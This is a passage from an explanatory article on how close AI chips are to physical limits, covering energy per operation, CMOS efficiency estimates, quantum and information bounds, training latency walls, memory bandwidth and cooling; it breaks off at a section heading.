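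Peak speed is another source of error, because a chip reaches it only when its multipliers are never idle. The share of the peak that a real task uses is called utilization, and it can be very low. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. When it generates text for a single user, it uses each 16-bit weight it reads for only one multiplication and one addition, so it cannot exceed 3.35 teraflops, or 0.3% of its peak.

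Makers can claim gains much larger than any in the table because utilization is low. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights that has to produce each piece of text within 50 milliseconds, NVIDIA projects that a rack of 72 GB200 chips will deliver 25 times as much output per watt as H100s. The chips' peak efficiency at 8 bits improved only 1.5-fold. Most of the projected gain probably comes from using 4-bit numbers and from faster links between the chips, which leave the multipliers idle less often. Buyers benefit from such gains, but the gains are a poor measure of how close the arithmetic is to a physical limit.

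Chip power also leaves out much of the electricity that a data centre uses. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) gives a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200 chips, or nearly 1,800 watts per chip, because processors, networking and fans need power too. Counting the whole server lowers Blackwell's 16-bit efficiency from 2.3 × 10¹² to 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Cooling and power conversion lower it further. NVIDIA estimates that a facility draws 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches its Blackwell systems, which reduces the figure to about 1.0 × 10¹². That is below the H100's chip-only efficiency, although Blackwell is the more efficient chip. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* gives about 24 kilowatts for the corresponding Rubin server, which works out to 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, almost the same as the Blackwell server.

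NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips and a total 16-bit speed of 160 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), which works out at 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J. This is better than the figure for a single server, which is suspicious because a building should add overhead. The total seems to count every chip at full speed without providing full power for all of them. NVIDIA's guide to power management gives a maximum of 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, so 40,000 chips would need 126 megawatts for the racks alone. NVIDIA's method relies on chips rarely all needing full power at the same time. This is sensible for running a data centre, but it makes the combined peak speed a poor basis for an efficiency figure.

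### The most that CMOS could achieve

The ten-erasure minimum applies to any machine that discards its inputs, including machines that nobody knows how to build. Ho and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is how efficient a chip could become if it still used CMOS. Their model adds up two kinds of energy for each 4-bit FLOP:

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy of the transistors, where Q is the energy lost per switch and N is the number of switches. The second is the energy of the wires between them. A wire stores charge, so a circuit has to charge it to send a 1 and drain it to send a 0. Ho and colleagues explain that charging and draining a wire once turns CV² of energy into heat, where V is the supply voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. In the formula, c is the capacitance per metre, L is the average length of a wire, and each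 switch charges one wire.

| Quantity | Range in the model |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches (and wires) per 4-bit FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre, c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The need for reliability determines the energy per switch. The range is equivalent to 7 to 240 kT, which includes the 63 kT that would limit a large chip to one thermal error a year. Ho and colleagues based their upper estimate of the number of switches on the H100. Dividing its 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit FLOPs it completes per clock tick gives about 148,000 transistors per FLOP. By the square rule, a 16-bit multiplier should need only about 4,800. Even if just a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the overhead is about tenfold.

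Wires have been hard to improve for longer than transistors have. Their capacitance per metre depends mainly on their shape and the insulating material around them, so making everything smaller hardly changes it. In industry roadmaps it stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre from 2007 to 2022. The usual insulator, silicon dioxide, gives a wire about four times the capacitance it would have in empty space, so a better insulator can reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most. The bottom of the model's range optimistically assumes a ten-fold reduction.

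Shorter wires are a more promising way to save energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per switching transistor, which is five times the spacing between its transistor gates. They assume this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. The upper end of their range uses a gate spacing of 38 nanometres, which the industry expects by 2037. The lower end uses 2.5 nanometres, about the width of five silicon crystal cells.

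The 240-nanometre estimate is rough because Ho and colleagues attribute all of the H100's power to its wires and assume a 1-volt supply. At 0.7 volts, which is closer to what chips use, the same calculation would give wires twice as long.

### Why the voltage cannot fall much further

Lowering the supply voltage saves more energy than any other change to the wires, because a wire's energy use depends on the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut that energy use by a factor of 49. But a transistor needs a certain voltage to turn off properly.

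A transistor blocks current by raising an energy barrier in the path of the electrons. Thermal motion still carries some electrons over it, and the fraction with enough energy falls as e^(−E/kT), the same rule that governs accidental bit flips. Changing the voltage on the transistor's control terminal by ΔV raises the barrier by at most qΔV, where q is the charge of an electron. To reduce the current ten-fold, the voltage must therefore change by at least

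ΔV = (kT/q) ln 10

At 300 kelvin, kT/q is 25.9 millivolts and ln 10 is 2.30, so reducing the current by a factor of ten takes at least about 60 millivolts. Engineers call this the limit of 60 millivolts per decade, where a decade means a factor of ten. Reducing the current by a factor of 10,000 takes at least 240 millivolts, and reducing it by a factor of a million takes at least 360.

Better materials or manufacturing cannot overcome this limit in an ordinary transistor at room temperature, because it follows from the thermal energy of the electrons. It is still a mechanism limit, because it applies only to switches that work by raising an energy barrier that electrons must climb over.

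CMOS gates can in theory work at much lower voltages than these. Ho and colleagues cite a calculation by Swanson and Meindl that puts the minimum supply voltage at 36 millivolts, which in the ideal case equals 2(kT/q) ln 2. At that voltage the "on" current is only about four times the "off" current, since 10^(36/60) is about 4. Ho and colleagues think the extra circuits needed to correct errors would probably cancel the savings.

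Practical estimates are higher, but they vary. In 2005 Zhai and colleagues found that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages they run so slowly that the energy lost to leakage during each operation outweighs the saving. Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate of at least 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 volts to keep leakage low and 0.3 volts to provide enough current for the transistors to switch. The model's range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts covers all the practical estimates.

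### Leakage, and the result

Leakage used to look like a serious problem. Some studies of older designs reported 10 nanoamperes per transistor, which would waste 520 watts in a chip with as many transistors as the H100. Around 2010, manufacturers began to adopt the FinFET, a transistor whose control terminal wraps around three sides of the current-carrying channel and so controls the current much better. One measurement that Ho and colleagues use implies a leakage of 2 × 10⁻¹³ amperes per transistor, or about 0.01 watts for the whole chip. They expect leakage to fall further, so they leave it out of the model.

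They then ran a simulation that picks a random value for each remaining quantity from its range, calculates the energy per FLOP, and repeats this many times. It samples evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Because some of the quantities may depend on one another in unknown ways, the simulation also links them at random, so that sometimes they rise together and sometimes one falls as another rises.

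The geometric mean of the results, the usual average for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Dividing by 16 for the square rule gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

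### How far to trust the 200-fold figure

The paper contains several arithmetic slips, but none seems to affect the result. Ho and colleagues put kT ln 2 at 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is the value of kT; kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The difference hardly matters because their range for the energy per switch spans a factor of 33. When they calculate wire length, they print the H100's transistor count as 8 × 10¹¹, ten times too many, but their answer of 240 nanometres is consistent with the correct count.

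The wire calculation contains a more worrying error. According to the paper, wire energy alone would limit efficiency to between 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but its own parameters give about 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. The printed numbers match a calculation that uses V where the formula has V².

If the simulation had made the same mistake, the headline result would be wrong too. Without the square, the geometric mean of the energy per FLOP is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for the wires and 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for the transistors. The geometric mean of a sum is never less than the sum of the geometric means, so the total would be at least 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules and the efficiency at most 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, however the quantities depend on one another. The published result is higher, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, so the simulation appears to have used the correct formula.

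The assumptions are more doubtful than the arithmetic. At the optimistic end of the range, a switch uses only 7 kT, and by the e^(−E/kT) rule about one switch in 1,400 would fail. No ordinary processor could work with so many errors. The optimistic end of the voltage range also conflicts with ignoring leakage. To keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, designers have to lower the voltage at which its transistors turn on, and each 60-millivolt reduction raises the leakage about tenfold.

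At the model's average efficiency, a chip doing as many 4-bit FLOPs per second as the H100 does at 16 bits would use about 0.2 watts. Current FinFET leakage at 0.1 volts would add less than 0.002 watts. But if the chip's transistors turned on at a voltage 180 millivolts lower, leakage would rise a thousand-fold, to 1.6 watts, and make up most of the total. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can ignore leakage only if the voltage stays high enough, and they leave its effect at low voltage for further work. If the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, a typical wire in the model would use about five times as much energy.

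Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. The square rule treats a 16-bit floating-point number as a 16-bit whole number, but only 11 of its bits take part in the multiplication. Most of the others record the position of the binary point, and the multiplier only adds those. Multiplying two 11-bit numbers takes 121 single-bit products, about 8 times the 16 that two 4-bit whole numbers need. Dividing by 8 instead of 16 would double the 16-bit limit and raise the H100's room for improvement to a factor of about 400.

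The model's biggest omission is the energy used to fetch numbers from separate memory chips. The only wires it covers are the short ones inside the arithmetic units, which use much less energy. Its limit therefore applies to CMOS arithmetic, and a complete chip running an AI model would have a lower maximum efficiency unless it reused each number many times. The model also excludes machines that avoid these losses by working differently, such as reversible circuits, analog circuits, optical links and designs that compute inside the memory.

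Earlier estimates also give reason for caution. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Frank put the maximum for the technology of the time at about 10 billion FLOPs per second per watt, using 64-bit numbers. The H100's matrix units reach 67 teraflops at that precision, or about 96 billion FLOPs per second per watt. This doesn't prove Frank wrong about 2005 technology, but it shows that a limit that assumes a fixed technology can become obsolete within twenty years. Ho and colleagues partly avoid this problem by allowing for much smaller transistors and wires. Their estimate is the best available for CMOS, though only its order of magnitude is reliable.

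### How much of the room newer chips have used

Ho and colleagues used the H100 as their reference chip. Comparing newer chips with the same limit shows how much of the gap NVIDIA has closed since then. The limit for the 8-bit row below is a quarter of the 4-bit limit, again by the square rule.

| Precision | CMOS limit (FLOP/J) | Room: H100 | Room: Blackwell B200 | Room: Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
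| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 | 130 | 130 to 170 |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 415 | 260 | 120 to 155 |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | no 4-bit format | 520 | 240 to 310 |

At 16 bits, Blackwell is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, out of the total factor of 207. Rubin is 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, depending on its true power rating. Two generations of chips have therefore covered less than a tenth of the distance, measured in orders of magnitude. At 8 bits, Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient as the H100, which is up to a fifth of the distance.

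The difference reflects what NVIDIA chose to improve. By the square rule, a chip should be four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The H100 is only twice as fast, so its 8-bit arithmetic had more room to improve than its 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast, which meets the rule. Its dense speed only doubles from 8 bits to 4, so it still has more room to improve at 4 bits than at 8 or 16.

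These limits also show how much of the twelve-million-fold gap between the H100 and the ten-erasure minimum better CMOS could close. At 8 bits, it could reduce energy use by a factor of about 400. Closing the remaining factor of about 30,000 would require a different way of computing.

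## Check the bounds on speed, storage and distance

Besides energy, physics limits how fast a system can change, how much information it can hold and how quickly a signal can cross it. Designers can ignore the limits on speed and storage because they are far above what any real chip reaches. But distance already matters, because AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

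### The fastest possible operation

To flip a bit, a computer has to move a physical system from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t ≥ h/4E

where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The more energy a system has, the faster it can change.

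A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies, and each part cycles at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state only when the parts are far enough out of step to cancel. For an average energy E, the fastest case is an equal mix of energy 0 and energy 2E. The second part completes half a cycle in a time h/4E, at which point the cancellation is exact. Another half-cycle restores the original state, so one joule allows about 6 × 10³³ flips per second between two states. A computer has to pass through a long series of different states, and Margolus and Levitin found that the maximum rate for this is half as high, at 3 × 10³³ per second per joule.

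Earlier versions of the bound used the spread of the system's energy instead of its average. They set no maximum speed for a given average energy, because the spread can be arbitrarily large while the average stays the same. The new bound does set one, though warm devices probably cannot quite reach it. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the new bound exactly, and excludes any system with some chance of being in each of its possible states, a condition that heat tends to produce.

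Bremermann's limit, which Hans-Joachim Bremermann published in 1962, is an older bound on computing speed per kilogram. It combines E = mc² with the uncertainty principle to give c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, but putting E = mc² into the Margolus–Levitin formula gives a figure four times as high, so his order of magnitude was about right.

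Neither bound affects a real chip. One tick of the H100's clock lasts 0.55 nanoseconds, and flipping a bit in that time requires at least 3 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, about a ten-thousandth of the Landauer limit. A switch with the 63 kT needed for reliability could in principle flip in 0.6 femtoseconds, about 850,000 times faster than one tick of the H100's clock. The theorem requires the energy to be present in the system, but none of it has to become heat.

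### The largest possible memory

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the entropy, and so on the information, that an object can contain. If the object has total energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, the number of bits it can hold is at most

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. His argument was a thought experiment in which someone lowers the object to the edge of a black hole and lets it fall in. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the black hole's own entropy grows by an amount that depends on the energy it swallowed. If the object held more information than the formula allows, total entropy would fall, in breach of the second law.

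Physicists still argue about how general the bound is. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein writes that it is uncontroversial for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) calls it a conjecture whose truth depends on how one defines size, energy and entropy. The physicist Don Page proposed a counterexample in which conducting walls divide a sphere into n thin shells. A single photon could be in any of the shells, so its entropy grows with n while its energy hardly changes. Bekenstein replied that the walls are part of the object. Walls good enough to confine the photon have so much mass that the bound rises at least as fast as n⁴, far faster than the photon's entropy.

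This dispute doesn't matter for computer memory, because memory chips store far less than the bound allows. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the formula gives 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, or 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits.

### The ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd combined these ideas in an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed that it could use all of its energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. By the two-state form of the Margolus–Levitin formula, it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd calculated its memory as 2.1 × 10³¹ bits by counting the states available to a litre of radiation with that much energy. This is eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound, so the bound is very loose for a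 machine of this size.

Lloyd also estimated what a kilogram of ordinary matter could do if every atomic nucleus stored one bit. The table compares both machines with the H100, assuming that the H100's hardware weighs about a kilogram and that every transistor switches at every clock tick.

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
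| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10²⁵ |
| H100 | at most 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 6.4 × 10¹¹ |

The H100 is thus about 30 orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop in speed and 19 in memory. These gaps are a poor guide to future chips, because reaching the limit would mean turning the whole computer into radiation at 590 million kelvin. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. To get rid of its errors, even at a rate of one in 10¹⁰ operations, the computer would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. The ordinary-matter version would not have to become radiation, but nobody knows how to control 10²⁵ nuclei individually or read them all out. Lloyd calculated that reading or writing even 10²³ bits one after another, at 10¹² bits per second, would take about 10,000 years.

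Lloyd's most useful result for real hardware is that each bit in the ultimate laptop could flip about ten billion times before a signal crossed from one side to the other. Splitting the energy among more logic gates wouldn't change the total number of operations, but the gates would have to work mostly on local data. Even an ideal computer would spend most of its time waiting if its parts constantly needed each other's results.

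### How far a signal gets

During one tick of the H100's 1.83-gigahertz clock, light travels 16 centimetres in a vacuum or about 11 in glass fibre. Light could cross the longest side of a maximum-size die, about 3.3 centimetres, in a fifth of a tick, but signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower because resistance delays the wires' charging. Crossing a 100-metre data hall through fibre takes half a microsecond, or about 900 ticks.

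A delay like this often doesn't slow the computation. If the data a chip will need is predictable, the chip can request it early and do other work until it arrives. Delays add up only when each step needs the result of the previous one.

Most of the delay in current systems comes from design. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) puts the time for eight GPUs in one server to add up their results and share the total at about 10 microseconds. Physical law requires at least 3.3 nanoseconds for a signal to cross a metre at the speed of light, which is about 3,000 times shorter. The rest of the time goes on starting programs, passing through switches and waiting for the slowest chip, all of which engineers can work on.

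### Delay in a training run

A computer trains a language model on one batch of text at a time. For each batch, it calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, then adjusts the weights. Each batch needs the updated weights from the previous one, so the batches must run in order. Within each batch, the model's layers must also run in order, first forwards to produce the output and then backwards to calculate the adjustments.

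Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses these two sequences to derive a limit on training. Suppose a model has N weights and trains on 20N tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is roughly the best ratio under the widely used Chinchilla scaling law. With B tokens per batch, training takes 20N/B steps. Each step passes through L layers in both directions, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, so it includes 4L delays of length t_L. All the steps have to fit into the training time t, which means

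N ≤ t × B / (80 × L × t_L)

With a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, a model can have at most about 440 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs, spread over 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. Adding chips would not raise this limit, because the delays alone would fill the three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the limit the latency wall.

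When the paper was written, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. With the same batch size, a run of that size would need only about 3 million steps. Each step could then take 2.4 seconds, and the delays would take up less than 0.2% of that time.

### When chips start to wait for data

A growing cluster becomes less efficient long before it reaches the latency wall, because its chips have too much data to move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied this with a simplified model consisting only of matrix multiplications, which account for most of the work in current language models. A cluster can divide that work by giving different chips different parts of the batch, slices of each matrix, layers, or "experts" (alternative blocks of weights that each process only some of the tokens). All four methods require the chips to exchange data.

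Dividing the work also shrinks the matrices on each chip, so the chip does fewer calculations with each number it fetches from memory. For 8-bit numbers, the H100 needs matrices of about 900 by 900 to keep its multipliers busy. With smaller matrices, the multipliers are idle part of the time because data arrives from memory too slowly.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searched combinations of the four methods for the fastest three-month training run on a given cluster. They counted a run as inefficient once utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. H100s reached that point at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. The older A100s reached it at 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its memory and network links. Larger runs are still possible above the threshold, at a higher cost, up to the latency wall.

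They then changed the hardware in the simulation. The table below refers to NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In the baseline, it joins only the eight chips in each server. Dense models use all their weights for every token, while sparse models use only some of their experts for each.

| Hardware | Threshold, dense models (FLOPs) | Threshold, sparse models (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
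| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both changes | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and ten times shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, shorter delays alone raise the threshold 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but both together raise it 2,500-fold, because removing one bottleneck mostly leaves the other as the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that combining the two may be unrealistically optimistic, and they expect better connections to raise the threshold at most 100-fold.

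They also think delays could fall about ten-fold at most with anything like current technology. At 0.9 microseconds, the speed of light would start to matter too. Light travels only 180 metres through fibre in that time, so chips that exchange results at every layer would have to be in the same building, even if nothing else delayed the signals.

Some newer hardware has moved toward the faster links. NVIDIA's GB200 and Rubin racks connect 72 GPUs with NVLink, nine times as many as the H100 server in the simulation. That should raise the threshold, but the newer chips also do more arithmetic per second, which tends to lower it. The published figures stop at the H100, so they don't show the net effect.

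Cost may limit training runs first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs on H100s would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the much lower threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs in about three years. That would require 400-fold growth, which would take about four years at the rate Epoch assumes, 4 to 5 times a year.

### How large a batch can be

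Both limits depend on the square of B/L, the batch size divided by the number of layers. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, which allows a model with twice as many weights and four times as much training compute. But larger batches eventually stop helping. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and once the estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues proposed that the improvement from one step is

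ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/B)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and b_noise measures the noise. A batch of size b_noise achieves half the maximum, and one ten times as large achieves 91%, at ten times the cost. The size at which returns start to fall off is called the critical batch size.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, so that ten times the compute allows batches only 1.5 times as large. They estimated from earlier models that the number of layers grows at nearly the same rate, which keeps B/L roughly constant. If the critical batch size instead grows at the faster rate reported by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the threshold for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOPs. This increase of five orders of magnitude is larger than the effect of any hardware change in the table.

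Later evidence favours something in between. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens. When Epoch AI put this formula into the model, the threshold moved to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit with the same exponent, 0.47, for a model with 302 million weights. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which the critical batch size grew with compute, mainly because larger runs used more tokens. The baseline threshold is therefore probably too low, but the size of the error is uncertain because applying the fit to a model at the latency wall means extrapolating to more than a million times as many weights.

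*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas the theory behind the baseline predicts that it keeps rising as the model improves. Training can use this pattern by starting with small batches and enlarging them along the way. In the paper's test of this method, the smaller model reached a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. If the same saving applied to the largest runs, the latency wall would move up about threefold.

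Model shape is even less certain. A model with fewer but wider layers has fewer sequential steps, and keeping the number of layers fixed while batches grow would raise the latency wall by many orders of magnitude. Little published research shows how much this would reduce performance. Batch size and the number of layers are properties of the training method, so the latency wall is a mechanism limit on this way of training. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* starts its range for the wall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, further evidence that the wall's position is known only roughly.

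### A chip waiting for its memory

The memory bottleneck is clearer when running a finished model than when training one. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. The chip must read all the weights to produce each token, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic for that token, 140 billion FLOPs, takes 0.07 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce at most 48 tokens per second for one user, and its multipliers are idle more than 99% of the time.

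A chip that serves many users together can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With about 300 users, reading the weights would take as long as the arithmetic. But the chip also has to store the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of each user's conversation. In a typical model of this size, the cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The 10 gigabytes left on the H100 have room for only seven such users, so utilization is about 2%.

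Spreading the model over eight H100s leaves 570 gigabytes for conversations, enough for about 430 users. Reading the model and all the conversations from memory now takes 24 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes just under 4, so utilization rises to 16%. It cannot rise much further while conversations are this long, because each user's stored results cannot be reused for other users.

This waiting comes from the ratio between the H100's arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second. The designers chose both, and no physical law requires the waiting.

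### The energy of moving a bit

Reading the 70 billion weights once takes 2.8 joules at the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues give for main memory, while the arithmetic takes about 0.05 joules at the chip's rated efficiency. Data movement is also central to Dettmers's argument.

The energy depends mostly on where the data are. The figures below for on-chip memory are widely used estimates that the computer architect Mark Horowitz published in 2014, based on older 45-nanometre chips. The other figures are typical of recent hardware, and the two for links come from NVIDIA's power ratings.

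| Source or route | Energy per bit (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Small on-chip memory, 8 kilobytes | 0.16 |
| Larger on-chip memory, 1 megabyte | 1.6 |
| High-bandwidth memory beside the processor | 4 to 5 |
| Short link between two chips in one module | 1.3 |
| Plug-in optical link across a data hall | 19 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips next to the processor. Its energy per bit is higher than a short link's because it includes reading the memory cells as well as sending the data.

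The physical minimum is far lower. Lloyd gives kT ln 2 as the least energy needed to send one bit through a channel with noise at temperature T, whatever the distance. HBM uses more than a billion times that much energy per bit. Much of the difference comes from charging metal wires, a mechanism limit that can be reduced by shortening the wires or sending the bits as light.

### Why the memory cannot all go on the chip

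On-chip memory would solve much of the problem, but it takes up too much space. It is usually SRAM (static random-access memory), which stores each bit in six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. In the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, the smallest SRAM cell covers about 0.021 square micrometres. For the 70-billion-weight model, the cells alone would cover 11,800 square millimetres, about the area of 14 dies of the maximum size.

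SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC reduced the cell from 0.027 to 0.021 square micrometres between its 7- and 5-nanometre processes. The main version of its 3-nanometre process kept the same cell size, even though logic circuits became much denser. The 2-nanometre process brought only a modest improvement.

Variation between transistors is a large part of what limits how small an SRAM cell can be. The smaller transistors are, the more they differ from one another, and an SRAM cell works only if its transistors are well matched. A mismatched cell can lose its bit when the chip reads it. Designers of a chip with a billion cells have to allow for the worst of them, so they cannot make every cell as small as the best one could be. The transistors in the smallest cells already have the minimum width, so designers cannot make them narrower. This is an engineering limit for one type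 of cell, since SRAM is still very far from the Bekenstein bound and even from the thermal limits on storing a bit.

Main memory is denser because each DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) cell uses only one transistor and one capacitor, a device that stores charge. The capacitor leaks, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. DRAM usually sits on separate chips because it needs a different manufacturing process from fast logic.

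### Wider, closer and optical connections

Manufacturers have mostly responded by adding more wires. The HBM4 standard, published in 2025, doubles the data connections on each stack from 1,024 to 2,048 and allows each stack to transfer about 2 trillion bytes per second. In early 2026, NVIDIA announced a memory bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second for Rubin, 6.6 times that of the H100. Rubin's dense 8-bit arithmetic is 8.8 times as fast as the H100's, so it has to reuse each number more at that precision, but its 16-bit arithmetic is only four times as fast, so there it can reuse each number less.

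Another approach is to bring memory and arithmetic closer together. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes growing interest in stacking processors and memory vertically, which could provide more bandwidth than HBM. Vertical connections can be very short and cover the whole surface of a chip, whereas HBM connects along the processor's edges. Some proposals put computing circuits in the bottom layer of the HBM stack.

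The same paper describes high-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk proposed and SK Hynix later joined in developing. It stacks flash memory, the type used in phones and memory cards, the way HBM stacks its memory. Flash stores far more data in the same space but writes slowly and wears out. These drawbacks matter less for a finished model's weights, which the chip reads constantly and almost never changes, but the stored results of conversations change with every token and would still need faster memory.

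Optical links help over longer distances because a signal in fibre loses very little energy over a hundred metres. Most of the power goes to converting between electrical signals and light. In 2025 NVIDIA announced network switches with the converters inside the switch's own package, and claimed that this cut power from 30 to 9 watts for each connection of 1.6 trillion bits per second, or from 19 to under 6 picojoules per bit. Sending a bit across a hall would then take close to the energy of reading one from HBM, but the light would not arrive any sooner. These links only carry data, while optical computers would also use light to do the arithmetic.

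### Getting the heat out

Packing components closer together makes them harder to cool. The H100's die covers 8.1 square centimetres, so the chip's 700 watts amount to about 86 watts per square centimetre if nearly all the heat comes from the die. Rubin's two dies reach roughly 105 to 135, depending on the chip's power rating. A surface at 360 kelvin (87 °C) radiates only about 0.1 watts per square centimetre, so a liquid or moving air has to carry away almost all the heat.

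Heat leaves a chip faster when the temperature difference between the chip and its coolant is larger. Silicon chips normally have to stay below about 100 °C, which limits that difference to several tens of degrees. The heat that can cross a square centimetre under those conditions depends on the materials and on how close the coolant gets to the transistors, and physical law sets no fixed maximum. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease pumped water through microscopic channels cut into the silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimetre, nine times the H100's heat density, with the chip about 71 °C warmer than the incoming water. The engineering problem is that the channels need high pressure and clog easily.

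More efficient chips also relax the limit. The maximum number of operations per second per square centimetre is the heat the cooling can remove from that area multiplied by the chip's FLOP/J. At 86 watts and 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, the maximum is 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per square centimetre at 16 bits. At the CMOS efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the same cooling would support about 200 times as many operations per second.

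Stacking chips runs into a geometric limit on cooling that better materials only postpone. Doubling a solid block of computing hardware in every direction gives it eight times the volume producing heat but only four times the surface releasing it. Beyond some size, a dense machine needs coolant channels running through it, which push its parts further apart and lengthen the wires. Stacking memory on a processor also exposes the memory to the processor's heat. DRAM leaks charge faster when hot, so it needs more frequent refreshing, which uses energy and takes up time when the processor could be reading data.

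## Sort physical laws from engineering barriers

The speed of light, memory bandwidth and heat all limit AI hardware, but only the speed of light is a law of nature. People often call any persistent obstacle a physical limit because physics explains how every device behaves. Five questions help decide whether a claimed limit is a physical law or a limit of mechanism, engineering or cost.

### Questions to ask of a claimed limit

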